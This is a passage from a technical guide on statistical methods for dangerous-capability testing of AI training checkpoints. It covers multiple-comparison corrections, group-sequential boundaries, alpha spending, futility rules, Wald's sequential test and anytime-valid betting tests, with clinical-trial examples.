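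Controlling the false discovery rate suits a geneticist who will follow up a hundred candidates and can accept five false ones. It suits a training run poorly, because one alarm may be enough to stop the run. If the model has crossed no threshold, every alarm is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, so controlling it is no more lenient than a family-wise correction in the runs where false alarms matter most. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which concerns experiments inside companies, similarly objects that when about 70% of the effects under test are null, a large share of the extra findings the method allows will be false. The standard method also needs all the p-values at once, but a developer gets its checkpoints one at a time.

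### How capabilities and test settings enlarge the family

A family of 12 tests grows to 36 if a developer covers three domains, and to 144 if it also tests a safety-trained and a helpful-only version of each checkpoint, both with and without extended thinking. Without a correction, a false alarm is then almost certain (about 97% if every true rate is at the threshold and the tests are independent). A Bonferroni correction limits this risk but makes missed crossings much more likely.

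| Tests in the family | Alarm bound | Power at a true rate of 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 78% |
| 12 | 28.1% | 49% |
| 36 | 29.0% | 37% |
| 144 | 30.1% | 25% |

Groundwater monitoring has long faced this problem. A site with many wells and chemicals can require hundreds of comparisons each time it is tested, and the standards body ASTM (2017) warns that at least one failure is then virtually guaranteed, even with a false positive rate of 1% per test. For tests that compare a well with natural background levels, EPA suggests a total false positive rate of 10% across all wells, chemicals and evaluations in a year. For tests against a fixed health standard, however, it considers the number of tests unimportant, because clean water is very unlikely to exceed a limit well above its normal level.

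The same reasoning applies to models, since checkpoints well below the threshold rarely set off an alarm. Dividing the allowed error equally among all 144 tests therefore assigns most of it to tests that are unlikely to raise an alarm anyway. A developer that knows roughly where its model stands can do better by dividing it unevenly over the run. Bonferroni also overcorrects when results are closely related, as they will be if two versions of a checkpoint answer the same questions.

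Under a clearance rule that requires a checkpoint to pass in every domain, an unsafe checkpoint is still cleared at most 2.5% of the time, however many capabilities are tested, because it would have to pass in the domain where it is unsafe. But with 200 tasks per test, and assuming independence, a safe model at 12% in all three domains would pass all three tests only about 63% of the time. It would pass all 36 tests in a run less than 1% of the time, so the rule would stop nearly every safe run.

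Testing several capabilities usually takes more samples than testing one. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that estimating a model's performance in m unrelated settings can require a number of samples proportional to m, and that finding only the worst setting is no easier. When the settings overlap, evaluators can use fewer samples by drawing one shared pool of tasks and reweighting the answers for each setting. This could help with two prompt formats for the same biology questions, but it would help little with biology and hacking, which have hardly any tasks in common.

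A developer can also enlarge the family without running another test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that if analysts choose the metric, the cutoff or the subset of tasks after seeing the results, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number they report. It recommends fixing these choices in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavorable ones. In drug trials, researchers keep the family small by naming a few primary endpoints, the results that a drug needs for approval, before the trial starts. A developer could likewise base the alarm on one test setting per domain, named in advance, and publish the results from the others as supporting evidence. The setting with the strongest elicitation would be the sensible choice, since a weaker one would make the alarm less sensitive.

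### The dispute over lenient correction

Some researchers think safety evaluations should use lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than with ordinary tools. They argue that missing a model that takes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and that a strict correction such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They want studies to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern at a 5% significance level, and to report raw and corrected p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals.

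In the 200-task example, applying a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests prevents about 2.3 false alarms per 100 tests of a model at the threshold, but adds about 29 missed crossings per 100 tests of a model at 28%. If one test in thirteen involves a real crossing, the correction does as much good as harm only when a false alarm is about as bad as a missed crossing. If a missed crossing is a hundred times as bad, the correction is worthwhile only when fewer than about one test in 1,300 involves a real crossing.

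Under a clearance rule, a looser significance level has the opposite effect and leads to more wrong clearances. A developer that raised the level from 2.5% to 10% would clear four times as many models at the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues do not propose loosening the level for clearance. They say that before anyone describes a model as safe, an equivalence test (a form of clearance rule) should show that its effect lies within limits chosen in advance. Kaur also ties the standard for clearance to how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, a clean result must shift the odds toward safety by a factor of a hundred. Distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate to that standard takes 915 prompts with no harmful responses, or 9,204 if both rates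 are ten times lower.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* argues that false positives erode people's trust in the system that produces them, which is a reason to avoid lenient correction. Its evidence comes from company experiments, where the stakes are lower, and a safety team might take alarms more seriously. But even a team that trusted most alarms could do worse without correction. An uncorrected alarm detects 78% of models at 28%, and a corrected one detects 49%. If frequent false alarms led staff to dismiss more than about three in eight of the real ones, they would act on fewer crossings than with the corrected alarm.

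Developers may also respond to false alarms by loosening the threshold, which Google's framework sometimes allows for alerts. A developer that raised its bound from 25.5% to 28.1% in response to false alarms would have the same power as one that had used Bonferroni from the start. But it would have chosen the new bound after seeing which results were inconvenient, and nothing would stop it from raising the bound again.

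Much of the disagreement goes away if an alarm leads to a larger test before anyone halts the run. Suppose the developer uses a 10% significance level for the routine 200 tasks and follows each alarm with 600 new tasks at a level of about 2.1%. Training stops only if both tests raise an alarm. For a model at the threshold, the combined false alarm rate is 10% of 2.1%, or 0.21%, the same as with Bonferroni over twelve tests, and the follow-up adds an average of only 60 tasks per checkpoint. The power at a true rate of 28% is about 91%, against 49% for Bonferroni on 200 tasks alone. The developer has to write the 600 tasks in advance and keep them out of routine use, and staff have to get used to first alarms that are often false.

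## Planned early looks at one checkpoint: group-sequential designs and alpha spending

If each task in a larger follow-up test takes an AI agent hours, or an expert has to grade every answer, a developer will want to read the results as they arrive and stop once the conclusion is clear. Clinical researchers have the same problem, and their standard methods fit this case well because the checkpoint does not change during the test.

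Group-sequential designs test accumulating data several times, using boundaries that keep the overall error rate fixed. In the 200-task example, the developer runs the tasks in five batches of 40 and may stop after any batch. The threshold is still a true success rate of 20%, and the permitted false alarm rate still 2.5%.

### How errors build up over repeated looks

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often an analyst who tests at the 5% level at every look will get a false positive. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of course slides on clinical trials, compares their figures with the rates for independent tests.

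| Looks | Equally spaced looks at accumulating data | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

These tests are two-sided, so an extreme result in either direction counts. For a one-sided test at 2.5%, the rates are about half as large, so five uncorrected looks at a model at the threshold would produce a false alarm about 7% of the time.

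Because the looks share data, the error rates are lower than for independent tests, and each extra look adds less than the one before. The second look adds 3.3 percentage points to the error rate, but the fifth adds only 1.6. Looks that share little data behave almost like independent tests. SISCER's example is one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000, which together have an error rate of nearly 9.8%.

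However, the total probability of a false alarm never stops growing as looks are added. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, puts it at 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000. The designs in this section avoid this unlimited growth by fixing the final number of tasks in advance. A developer that wants to keep testing with no planned end needs an anytime-valid test instead.

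To correct for the looks exactly, a statistician needs to know how their results vary together. Let Y₁ be the number of successes in the first batch, minus the 8 expected at the threshold, divided by the standard deviation of about 2.5. Define Y₂ to Y₅ in the same way for the other batches. If the model is at the threshold, each Y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the batches are independent. The test statistic after k batches is

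Z_k = (Y₁ + … + Y_k) / √k,

which is the number of standard errors by which the score so far exceeds 20%. An earlier look j and a later look k have j batches in common. The newer batches are independent of the old ones and add nothing to the covariance, so the correlation is j / (√j × √k). This simplifies to √(j/k), the formula from *Early Stopping*, and comes to 0.45 between the first and last looks and 0.89 between the last two.

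With two equally spaced looks and the usual bound of 1.96 at each, these correlations give a total false alarm rate of about 4.2%. Raising both bounds to 2.178 brings it back to 2.5%. With more looks, a computer calculates the rate one batch at a time. It takes the distribution of the running total among tests that have not yet stopped, adds the next batch, and records the probability that the new total is above the boundary. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, trace this recursive method to Armitage and his colleagues.

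### The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Many different sets of bounds give a total of 2.5%. Pocock's solution uses the same bound at every look. For five looks, the bound is 2.413, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.0079, or 0.0158 for a two-sided test at 5%.

O'Brien and Fleming start with a very high bound and lower it as data accumulate. Their bound at look k is a constant divided by √k. For five looks the constant is 4.562, so the bounds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

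Multiplying Z_k by √k gives the running total of the Ys, so dividing the bound by √k requires the same running total at every look. In the 200-task example, the alarm sounds whenever the model has at least 11.5 more successes than expected from a model at the threshold. Since successes are whole numbers, that means 12 more, whether the developer has run 40 tasks or 200.

Pocock illustrated his method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After five looks, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other. The two-sided p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was above Pocock's threshold of 0.0158 for each look, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive. The same final result would have been barely significant under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which allows so few false alarms at early looks that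 its final threshold is close to that of a single test.

This is also why it reduces power only slightly. SISCER gives the example of a trial that needs 165 patients in each group for 90% power with a single analysis. With four looks, the trial needs 168 per group under an O'Brien-Fleming boundary and 195 under a Pocock boundary. According to SISCER, Pocock himself recommends against using his procedure.

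The Haybittle-Peto rule is a cruder alternative. In its modified form, the analyst stops early only if the one-sided p-value is 0.001 or less, and at the last of five looks uses a threshold of 0.025 minus four times 0.001, which is 0.021. This is a Bonferroni correction with most of the allowed error reserved for the last look, so it works for any timing and any pattern of dependence between looks. Its weakness is that the bound, measured in standard errors, drops suddenly at the last look. A model's result could miss the bound at 160 tasks, fall slightly on the same scale by 200, and still set off the alarm.

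### From boundaries to success counts

To turn a bound c into a number of successes after n tasks, the developer takes the expected number at the threshold and adds c standard deviations:

0.2n + c × √(0.16n).

Rounding up gives the following alarm counts.

| Tasks completed | Expected at 20% | Pocock alarm | O'Brien-Fleming alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 80 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| 120 | 24 | 35 | 36 |
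| 160 | 32 | 45 | 44 |
| 200 | 40 | 54 | 52 |

These counts come from the normal curve and are slightly too lenient. When the success rate is 20%, the distribution of successes has a longer upper tail than the normal curve, so high scores occur by luck more often than the formula predicts. An exact binomial calculation for a model at the threshold gives a total false alarm rate of about 3.0% for the Pocock counts and 2.9% for the O'Brien-Fleming counts. Raising the first two Pocock counts to 16 and 26, and the last O'Brien-Fleming count to 53, lowers both rates to about 2.3%, since no set of whole-number counts gives exactly 2.5%.

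The normal approximation becomes less reliable as the threshold rate or the batch size falls. With a 1% threshold and batches of 40, a model at the threshold would usually have no successes in the first batch, and the bounds above would be of very little use. Free software can do the exact calculation. Kirk and Fay wrote a package for pass-or-fail results that finds boundaries, p-values and confidence intervals, even if the developer checks after every task. Another package, by Wang (2024), computes boundaries for a single group of results using either the normal approximation or the exact binomial distribution.

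The next table compares the corrected counts with a single test of all 200 tasks, for a model whose true success rate is 30%.

| Design | False alarms at 20% | Power at 30% | Average tasks used at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 52 successes | 2.4% | 91% | 200 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 2.3% | 89% | 139 |
| Pocock, five looks | 2.3% | 87% | 125 |

O'Brien-Fleming saves about 30% of the tasks but loses two percentage points of power, while Pocock saves slightly more tasks and loses four points. Pocock's speed advantage is greatest when a model has improved dramatically. If training has raised the true rate to 50%, the corrected Pocock count triggers an alarm after the first 40 tasks about 92% of the time, compared with 56% for O'Brien-Fleming. But O'Brien-Fleming will almost certainly trigger an alarm by 80 tasks, so the delay is a single batch.

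There are practical reasons to demand strong evidence early. DeMets and Lan note that the first patients in a trial may not represent later ones, and SISCER adds that staff may not yet understand the protocol. Model evaluations have similar problems. A bug in the grading program is most likely to appear in the first batch, and if the developer looks at whichever 40 tasks finish first, it will mostly see quick ones. The developer should therefore assign tasks to batches at random and wait for each batch to finish before looking. With those precautions, O'Brien-Fleming is a sensible default, and Pocock makes sense if each batch takes days.

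### Spending functions and unplanned looks

Both boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, used the O'Brien-Fleming boundary with seven planned looks. It stopped almost a year early, after the test statistic reached 2.82 at the sixth look, above the bound of 2.23. Critics later pointed out that the monitoring board had met according to the calendar, so the number of deaths between looks varied. They also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an extra meeting. DeMets and Lan describe how these questions led them to develop alpha spending, which divides the permitted false-rejection probability among looks by a function chosen in advance.

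The function depends on the information fraction t, the share of the planned statistical information collected by the time of a look. Statistical information is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. For independent tasks of equal weight, it is proportional to the number of tasks, so t is n/N, where n is the number of tasks completed so far and N is the planned total. In a survival trial, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end.

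Write a for the total permitted error and A(t) for the part of it that the developer may have used by information fraction t. Every spending function starts at A(0) = 0 and ends at A(1) = a. Lan and DeMets proposed one that resembles the O'Brien-Fleming boundary,

A(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)],

and one that resembles Pocock's,

A(t) = a × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a/2. When the total error a is 2.5%, z is 2.2414. The two functions use up the allowed error at very different rates.

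| Tasks completed | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | less than 0.001% | 0.74% |
| 80 | 0.04% | 1.31% |
| 120 | 0.38% | 1.77% |
| 160 | 1.22% | 2.16% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The resulting bounds are close to the originals. For four looks, the software manual chapter *Spending functions* gives Pocock-type bounds between 2.350 and 2.368, compared with a constant 2.361 for the true Pocock boundary.

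SISCER works through a survival trial with 200 expected deaths and unequally spaced looks after 58, 110 and 200 deaths. The bounds depend only on the information fractions, so they also apply to a developer whose computing cluster delivers 58 of 200 task results first and 110 by the next day. At the first look the information fraction t is 0.29, and the O'Brien-Fleming-type function has released 0.00315% of error. A normal variable exceeds 4.00 with that probability, so the first bound is 4.00. At the second look t is 0.55 and the total error released is 0.25%. The second bound must make the chance of crossing at either look equal to 0.25%, and software that allows for the correlation between looks gives 2.81. The same calculation at the final look gives 1.97. Under the normal approximation, these bounds correspond to alarms at 24, 34 and 52 successes.

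The developer had to choose the spending function and the total number of tasks in advance, but not the number or timing of the looks. The timing must not depend on the scores, so scheduling an extra look because of a high score would break the rules. DeMets and Lan report that doing so usually has little effect on the error rate. Deliberately exploiting the timing can double the rate in the worst case, but with the common spending functions it raises the rate no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

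Adding tasks after the planned end is riskier. Once all 200 results are in, the spending function has allocated the full 2.5% false-alarm probability, leaving none for another look. If the model finishes with 51 successes and the evaluator runs 50 more tasks, an alarm at that point is not covered by the 2.5% guarantee. The evaluator may still have good reason to run them, but should report the result as a new test.

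Related questions can also make the calculation inaccurate. If translations of one problem fall in different batches, the batches are no longer independent. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same batch mostly avoids this, but the developer still has to use the larger standard error for grouped questions.

### Stopping because an alarm has become unlikely

An alarm boundary does not shorten the test for a safe checkpoint, because a model well below the threshold never reaches the boundary. Most checkpoints are safe, so most tests run through all 200 tasks. Clinical trials address the same problem with a futility rule, which stops a study when it has little chance of showing a benefit. The equivalent for an alarm rule is to stop when the remaining tasks are unlikely to produce an alarm.

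*Efficient use of interims* (Rufibach, 2023) lists low conditional power as one possible criterion. Conditional power is the probability of reaching the boundary given the results so far. Suppose a model has 20 successes after 120 tasks. With the O'Brien-Fleming counts, it would need 33 successes in the last 80 tasks to set off the alarm at the end. The probability of that would be less than 1% even if the model's true success rate were 28%. Another option is beta spending, which divides the permitted probability of a missed crossing among the looks, as alpha spending does with the permitted probability of a false alarm.

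Rufibach also lists a simpler criterion, which is to stop if the estimate points in the wrong direction. In the 200-task example, this could mean stopping after 120 tasks if the model has 24 or fewer successes, a score of 20% or below. If the model's true rate is 12%, the test would stop there more than 99% of the time, saving 80 tasks. If the true rate is 18%, it would stop about three quarters of the time. Futility rules always reduce power, because they occasionally stop a test that would have succeeded, but here the power at a true rate of 28% falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

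A futility rule also prevents some false alarms, since a few of the tests it stops would have ended in one by chance. A statistician can therefore lower the alarm boundary slightly and regain some power. The futility boundary is then binding, so evaluators must stop when the score crosses it. If they continue, they risk exceeding the permitted false alarm rate, as the statistics software company Stata warns in its manual. With a non-binding futility boundary, the statistician calculates the alarm boundary as if the futility rule did not exist, so evaluators can ignore the rule without exceeding the permitted rate.

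Non-binding boundaries suit safety testing better, because an evaluator who suspects that a poor prompt caused a low score should be free to continue testing. A binding rule would also gain almost nothing in the example, since the futility stop at 120 tasks prevents fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 tests of a model at the threshold.

A developer that stops testing for futility has learned only that further tasks from this suite would probably not set off the alarm, and the model may still have the capability being tested.

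### Separate boundaries for alarm and clearance

A developer that needs a positive case for safety can add a second boundary below the threshold, with its own 2.5% limit on wrong clearances. If this boundary mirrors the O'Brien-Fleming alarm, clearing a model requires at least 12 fewer successes than expected at the threshold. The developer can't clear a model after 40 tasks, because the expected number is only 8, but can clear it with 4 or fewer successes in 80 tasks, 12 or fewer in 120, 20 or fewer in 160, or 28 or fewer in 200. By exact calculation, a model at the threshold has about a 2.1% chance of being wrongly cleared. The counts meet the 2.5% limit without adjustment because the low tail of the distribution is thinner than the normal curve predicts.

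Early clearance saves the most tasks when the model is very weak. Testing a model with a true rate of 5% takes about 95 tasks on average. At a true rate of 12%, the average is about 160, and the model passes about 84% of the time, much as it would in a single test. If the score crosses neither boundary by the end, the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs a rule for handling it before testing starts.

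The two boundaries need not be symmetrical. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Many doctors were so confident of a benefit that the investigators proposed a one-sided test, for improvement only. The monitoring board instead set boundaries for both benefit and harm, each with a 2.5% error rate. By April 1989, 35 of the 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests had occurred among patients on the active drugs. The test statistic of −3.22 was beyond the harm boundary of −2.97, and the trial stopped two of its three drugs. When the trial continued with the third drug, the board allowed a 5% error rate for harm and kept 2.5% for benefit, so concluding that the drug was dangerous took less evidence than concluding that it worked.

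The equivalent in model testing is a lenient alarm boundary and a strict clearance boundary. A developer could allow a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a wrong clearance at the same checkpoint, each with its own spending function. Both limits apply only to that checkpoint, and each later checkpoint needs its own share of any error budget for the whole run.

### Scores from tests that stop early

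A test that stops at an alarm tends to overstate the model's ability, because it stops when the score is unusually high. With the O'Brien-Fleming counts, an alarm at the second look requires at least 28 successes in 80 tasks, so a model that triggers one there will have scored at least 35%, even if its true rate is 28%.

*Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, measures this bias in simulated trials with a true treatment effect of 0.35 and ten looks under a Pocock boundary. The average estimate was 0.53 in trials that found a significant effect and 0.23 in those that did not. Statisticians have methods for correcting such estimates, but researchers rarely use them.

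A model developer can act on an alarm and still run the remaining tasks, whereas a trial that has found a drug harmful cannot ethically keep giving it to patients to get a better estimate. If the developer always completes the planned 200 tasks, the final score is an ordinary average with no bias from early stopping. The alarm also remains valid. DeMets and Lan explain that, in theory, a result that has crossed the boundary remains valid whatever the later data show, although they admit that clinicians and even statisticians may be uncomfortable with this.

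### Group-sequential stopping in language-model evaluation

Researchers have begun to use these designs to cut the cost of benchmarks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied a Pocock spending function to existing results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They replayed the results in batches, looking first after 600 examples and then after every 100 more, out of about 14,400 in the full benchmark.

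The savings depended on how precise a score the evaluator wanted. Stopping once the 95% confidence interval had narrowed to 2.5 points either side of the score saved about 80% of the examples, while waiting until it had narrowed to 1.5 points saved about half.

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark. The method separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Much of that advantage probably comes from having more data for the close pairs, since the sequential method could use up to 14,400 examples.

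Their model-selection experiment is the closest to checkpoint testing. It discarded any model that scored below 60 points and measured the others until their confidence intervals narrowed to ±2 points. The method discarded 86 models early and used 30% of the examples, compared with 50% when it measured every model to the same precision. As with futility stopping, much of the saving came from models that were clearly above or below the 60-point threshold.

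A dangerous-capability suite offers less room for such savings. The first look in this study came after 600 examples, while the whole suite in the earlier example has only 200 tasks. Arviv and colleagues also assume independent examples, approximately normal test statistics and a number of looks fixed in advance. They did not correct for comparing many pairs of models. They warn that the stopping point can vary between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce unless evaluators control the randomness. They add that a user can in principle stop for any reason without losing the statistical guarantees. This holds within the planned looks, but not if the user keeps adding batches after the last one.

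*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, likewise finds that savings depend on difficulty and that models with similar performance may need almost the full set of questions. A checkpoint close to its threshold may also need almost all of its tasks. With both O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, a model whose true rate is exactly 20% would use about 199 of the 200 tasks on average, and the result would usually still be inconclusive.

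## Tests that stay valid whenever you stop

An evaluation of a model near the threshold can run all 200 planned tasks and still be inconclusive. The evaluator will then want to run more, but a group-sequential plan has no error allowance left for another look. Researchers often collect more data anyway. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

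The error guarantee of an anytime-valid test holds whenever the analyst chooses to stop. These tests are based on one that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. Wald's test fixes the conditions for stopping in advance, but not the number of tasks.

### Wald's test between two success rates

The sequential probability ratio test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) compares two specific hypotheses after every observation. It stops as soon as the data are much more probable under one than under the other.

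Suppose the developer treats a true success rate of 20% as unsafe and 10% as safe. It accepts a 2.5% chance of clearing a model at 20% and a 2.5% chance of calling a model at 10% unsafe. After each task, it updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 20% divided by their probability at 10%. The ratio starts at 1. A success is twice as probable at 20% as at 10%, so it doubles the ratio. A failure has a probability of 0.8 at 20% and 0.9 at 10%, so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.889.

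Write a for the permitted chance of clearing the unsafe model and b for the permitted chance of rejecting the safe one. Wald's test calls the model unsafe when the ratio reaches

(1 − a) / b

and clears it when the ratio falls to

a / (1 − b).

With both errors at 2.5%, these bounds are 39 and 1/39. Analysts usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. On that scale, the bounds are about +3.66 and −3.66. Each success adds 0.693 and each failure subtracts 0.118.

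Any sequence of results that ends at the upper bound of 39 is at least 39 times as probable for a model at 20% as for one at 10%. The model at 20% ends there at most 100% of the time, so the model at 10% ends there at most 1/39 of the time, or 2.56%, which is why 39 is about right. The same reasoning with the two models swapped limits wrong clearances.

The developer clears the model once its successes are at least about 4.5 below 14.5% of the number of tasks run, and calls it unsafe once they are at least about 4.5 above. After 100 tasks, 10 successes or fewer would clear the model and 20 or more would reject it. The developer can clear a model with no successes after 32 tasks. A fixed test that required no successes needed only 17 tasks, but it allowed the developer to check the results only once and failed most models with a 12% success rate.

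An "unsafe" result means less here than an alarm did in the earlier examples. A model that succeeds on 34 of 200 tasks (17%) ends Wald's test at the upper bound. This means its true success rate is probably above 10%, whereas an alarm was evidence of a rate above 20%. A developer using the test for clearance should read the upper bound as "not cleared".

The test saves tasks by stopping early when the results are clear. For a model at 10%, the logarithm of the ratio falls by an average of 0.0367 per task (0.9 × 0.118 minus 0.1 × 0.693). The test ends at −3.66 about 97.5% of the time and otherwise at +3.66, so its average end point is −3.48. It therefore needs about 95 tasks on average (3.48 divided by 0.0367), while a fixed test with the same two error rates needs 189. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to claims that a dangerous capability is absent, and report average savings of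 up to 40% when it is absent.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error probabilities as low can have a smaller average sample size at either of the two chosen rates. But a model's true rate may lie between them. Wald's formulas give the following approximate results.

| True success rate | Chance of clearance | Average tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100% | 47 |
| 10% | 97.5% | 95 |
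| 12% | 87% | 134 |
| 14.5% | 50% | 164 |
| 18% | 8% | 108 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 78 |

At 14.5% the ratio has no tendency to move in either direction, so it fluctuates at random until it happens to reach one of the bounds. About a third of such tests would run past 189 tasks, and more than one in twenty past 400. The evaluator can set a limit on the number of tasks, but must then report any test that reaches it as inconclusive, because choosing the nearer bound would raise the error rates.

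These averages also assume that the tasks are independent and equally likely to be solved, which *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) states as a requirement for Wald's formula. They are slightly too low because the ratio usually jumps past a bound instead of landing exactly on it. For example, a ratio of 38 rises to 76 if the model solves one more task.

This overshoot affects the error rates too. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the usual bounds guarantee only that the two errors add up to no more than the intended total, here 5%. Either one could slightly exceed 2.5%. Stricter bounds of 1/b and a, or 40 and 1/40 in the example, keep each error within its limit and still clear the model after 32 straight failures. Fischer and Ramdas also use the evidence that overshoot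 wastes, by cutting the ratio off at the bound and enlarging its earlier movements by as much as the error guarantee allows. Their test never stops later than the version with the stricter bounds, and in their simulations it needed fewer samples than the usual test.

### Betting against a hypothesis

A likelihood ratio can also be read as a gambler's money, which leads to tests that need no stopping rule. The gambler starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis that the model's true success rate is 20% or lower. Before each task, the gambler stakes some of the money on a success, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 20%. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 after a success and by 0.875 after a failure. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is less than 1, so the gambler can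 expect to lose money.

If the gambler becomes rich anyway, the hypothesis is probably false. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. It never goes below zero, and if the hypothesis is true its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the analyst stops. In 1939 Jean Ville proved the inequality that turns such a total into a test. If the hypothesis is true, then

P(the money ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a.

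With a at 2.5%, the alarm sounds if the gambler ever has 40 units.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 40 units. No stopping strategy can make a fair or unfavorable game profitable, so the expected final amount is at most 1. But if the gambler reached 40 units more than one time in 40, those wins alone would bring the expected amount above 1. The probability of reaching 40 units therefore cannot exceed one in 40.

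The evaluator can stop at any time because the 2.5% covers the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whether after the third task or the ten-thousandth. It doesn't matter why testing stopped when it did, even if the budget ran out or a manager saw a high score and asked for more tasks.

The model from the previous section finished with 51 successes in 200 tasks, one short of an alarm. With the bet above, the gambler would then have about 2.2 units, and the evaluator could run 50 more tasks without losing the 2.5% guarantee. The alarm would sound after 250 tasks if the model solved at least 18 of the extra 50.

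The guarantee fails if the gambler chooses a bet after seeing the result it applies to, or if the evaluator leaves out an inconvenient batch. It also fails if the evaluator gives up on a losing gambler and starts again with a fresh unit, because that begins a second test with its own chance of a false alarm.

Being able to stop at any time somewhat reduces the test's power. This gambler's test raises an alarm at 17 successes after 40 tasks, 37 after 120 and 57 after 200. The corrected Pocock counts were 16, 35 and 54, so checking after every task instead of five times requires only one to three more successes. If testing has no limit, a model that succeeds on 30% of tasks triggers the alarm after a little under 140 tasks on average. If the evaluator stops at 200, the power is about 80%, compared with 87% for Pocock and 89% for O'Brien-Fleming.

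The best bet size depends on the model's success rate. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.875 suit a model at 30%, but at 25% the gambler's money would hardly grow. Multipliers of 1.25 and 0.9375 suit a model at 25%, which would then take about 500 tasks to set off the alarm. An evaluator who doesn't know which rate to expect can split the starting unit between several bets and add up the results, because a mixture of fair bets is still fair. Compared with using only the better-suited bet, an equal split between these two delays the alarm by at most about 25 tasks for a model at 30% and about 94 for a model at 25%.

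A developer with a clearance rule can bet the other way, against the hypothesis that the rate is 20% or higher. If each failure multiplies the developer's money by 1.125 and each success halves it, the money passes 40 units after 32 straight failures, as in Wald's test. This bet uses the inverse of Wald's ratio and has no bound for calling the model unsafe. Ramdas and colleagues likewise distinguish Wald's original tests, which can end by accepting the null hypothesis and use a stopping rule the analyst sets beforehand, from anytime-valid tests, which can simply continue.

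### Confidence sequences and their width

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate 95% of the time if the analyst calculates it once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each task, with a 95% probability that they all contain the true rate. An evaluator can therefore stop at any point and report the current interval.

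To build a confidence sequence, the analyst imagines a separate gambler betting against each possible success rate. The interval after n tasks contains the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached 1/a, which is 20 units for a 95% sequence. The true rate drops out only if the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that ever happening is at most 5%.

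These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. If the results roughly follow a normal curve and the analyst mixes many sizes of bet, the interval extends on each side by the standard error times

√[ (1 + m/n) × (2 ln(1/a) + ln(1 + n/m)) ],

where m is a constant that the analyst chooses in advance. An ordinary 95% interval uses 1.96 instead. With m at 24, which makes the sequence tightest relative to an ordinary interval at about 200 tasks, a score of 20% gives these margins.

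| Tasks | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11.1 points | ± 18.4 points |
| 200 | ± 5.5 points | ± 8.6 points |
| 800 | ± 2.8 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | ± 1.8 points | ± 2.9 points |

Narrowing the sequence to ±5.5 points would take almost 500 tasks, about two and a half times as many as the ordinary interval needs. The disadvantage grows very slowly after that. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) models the width of a confidence sequence as a negative power of n multiplied by a factor that hardly changes as n increases. For a sequence like this one, the power is 1/√n, the rate at which an ordinary interval narrows.

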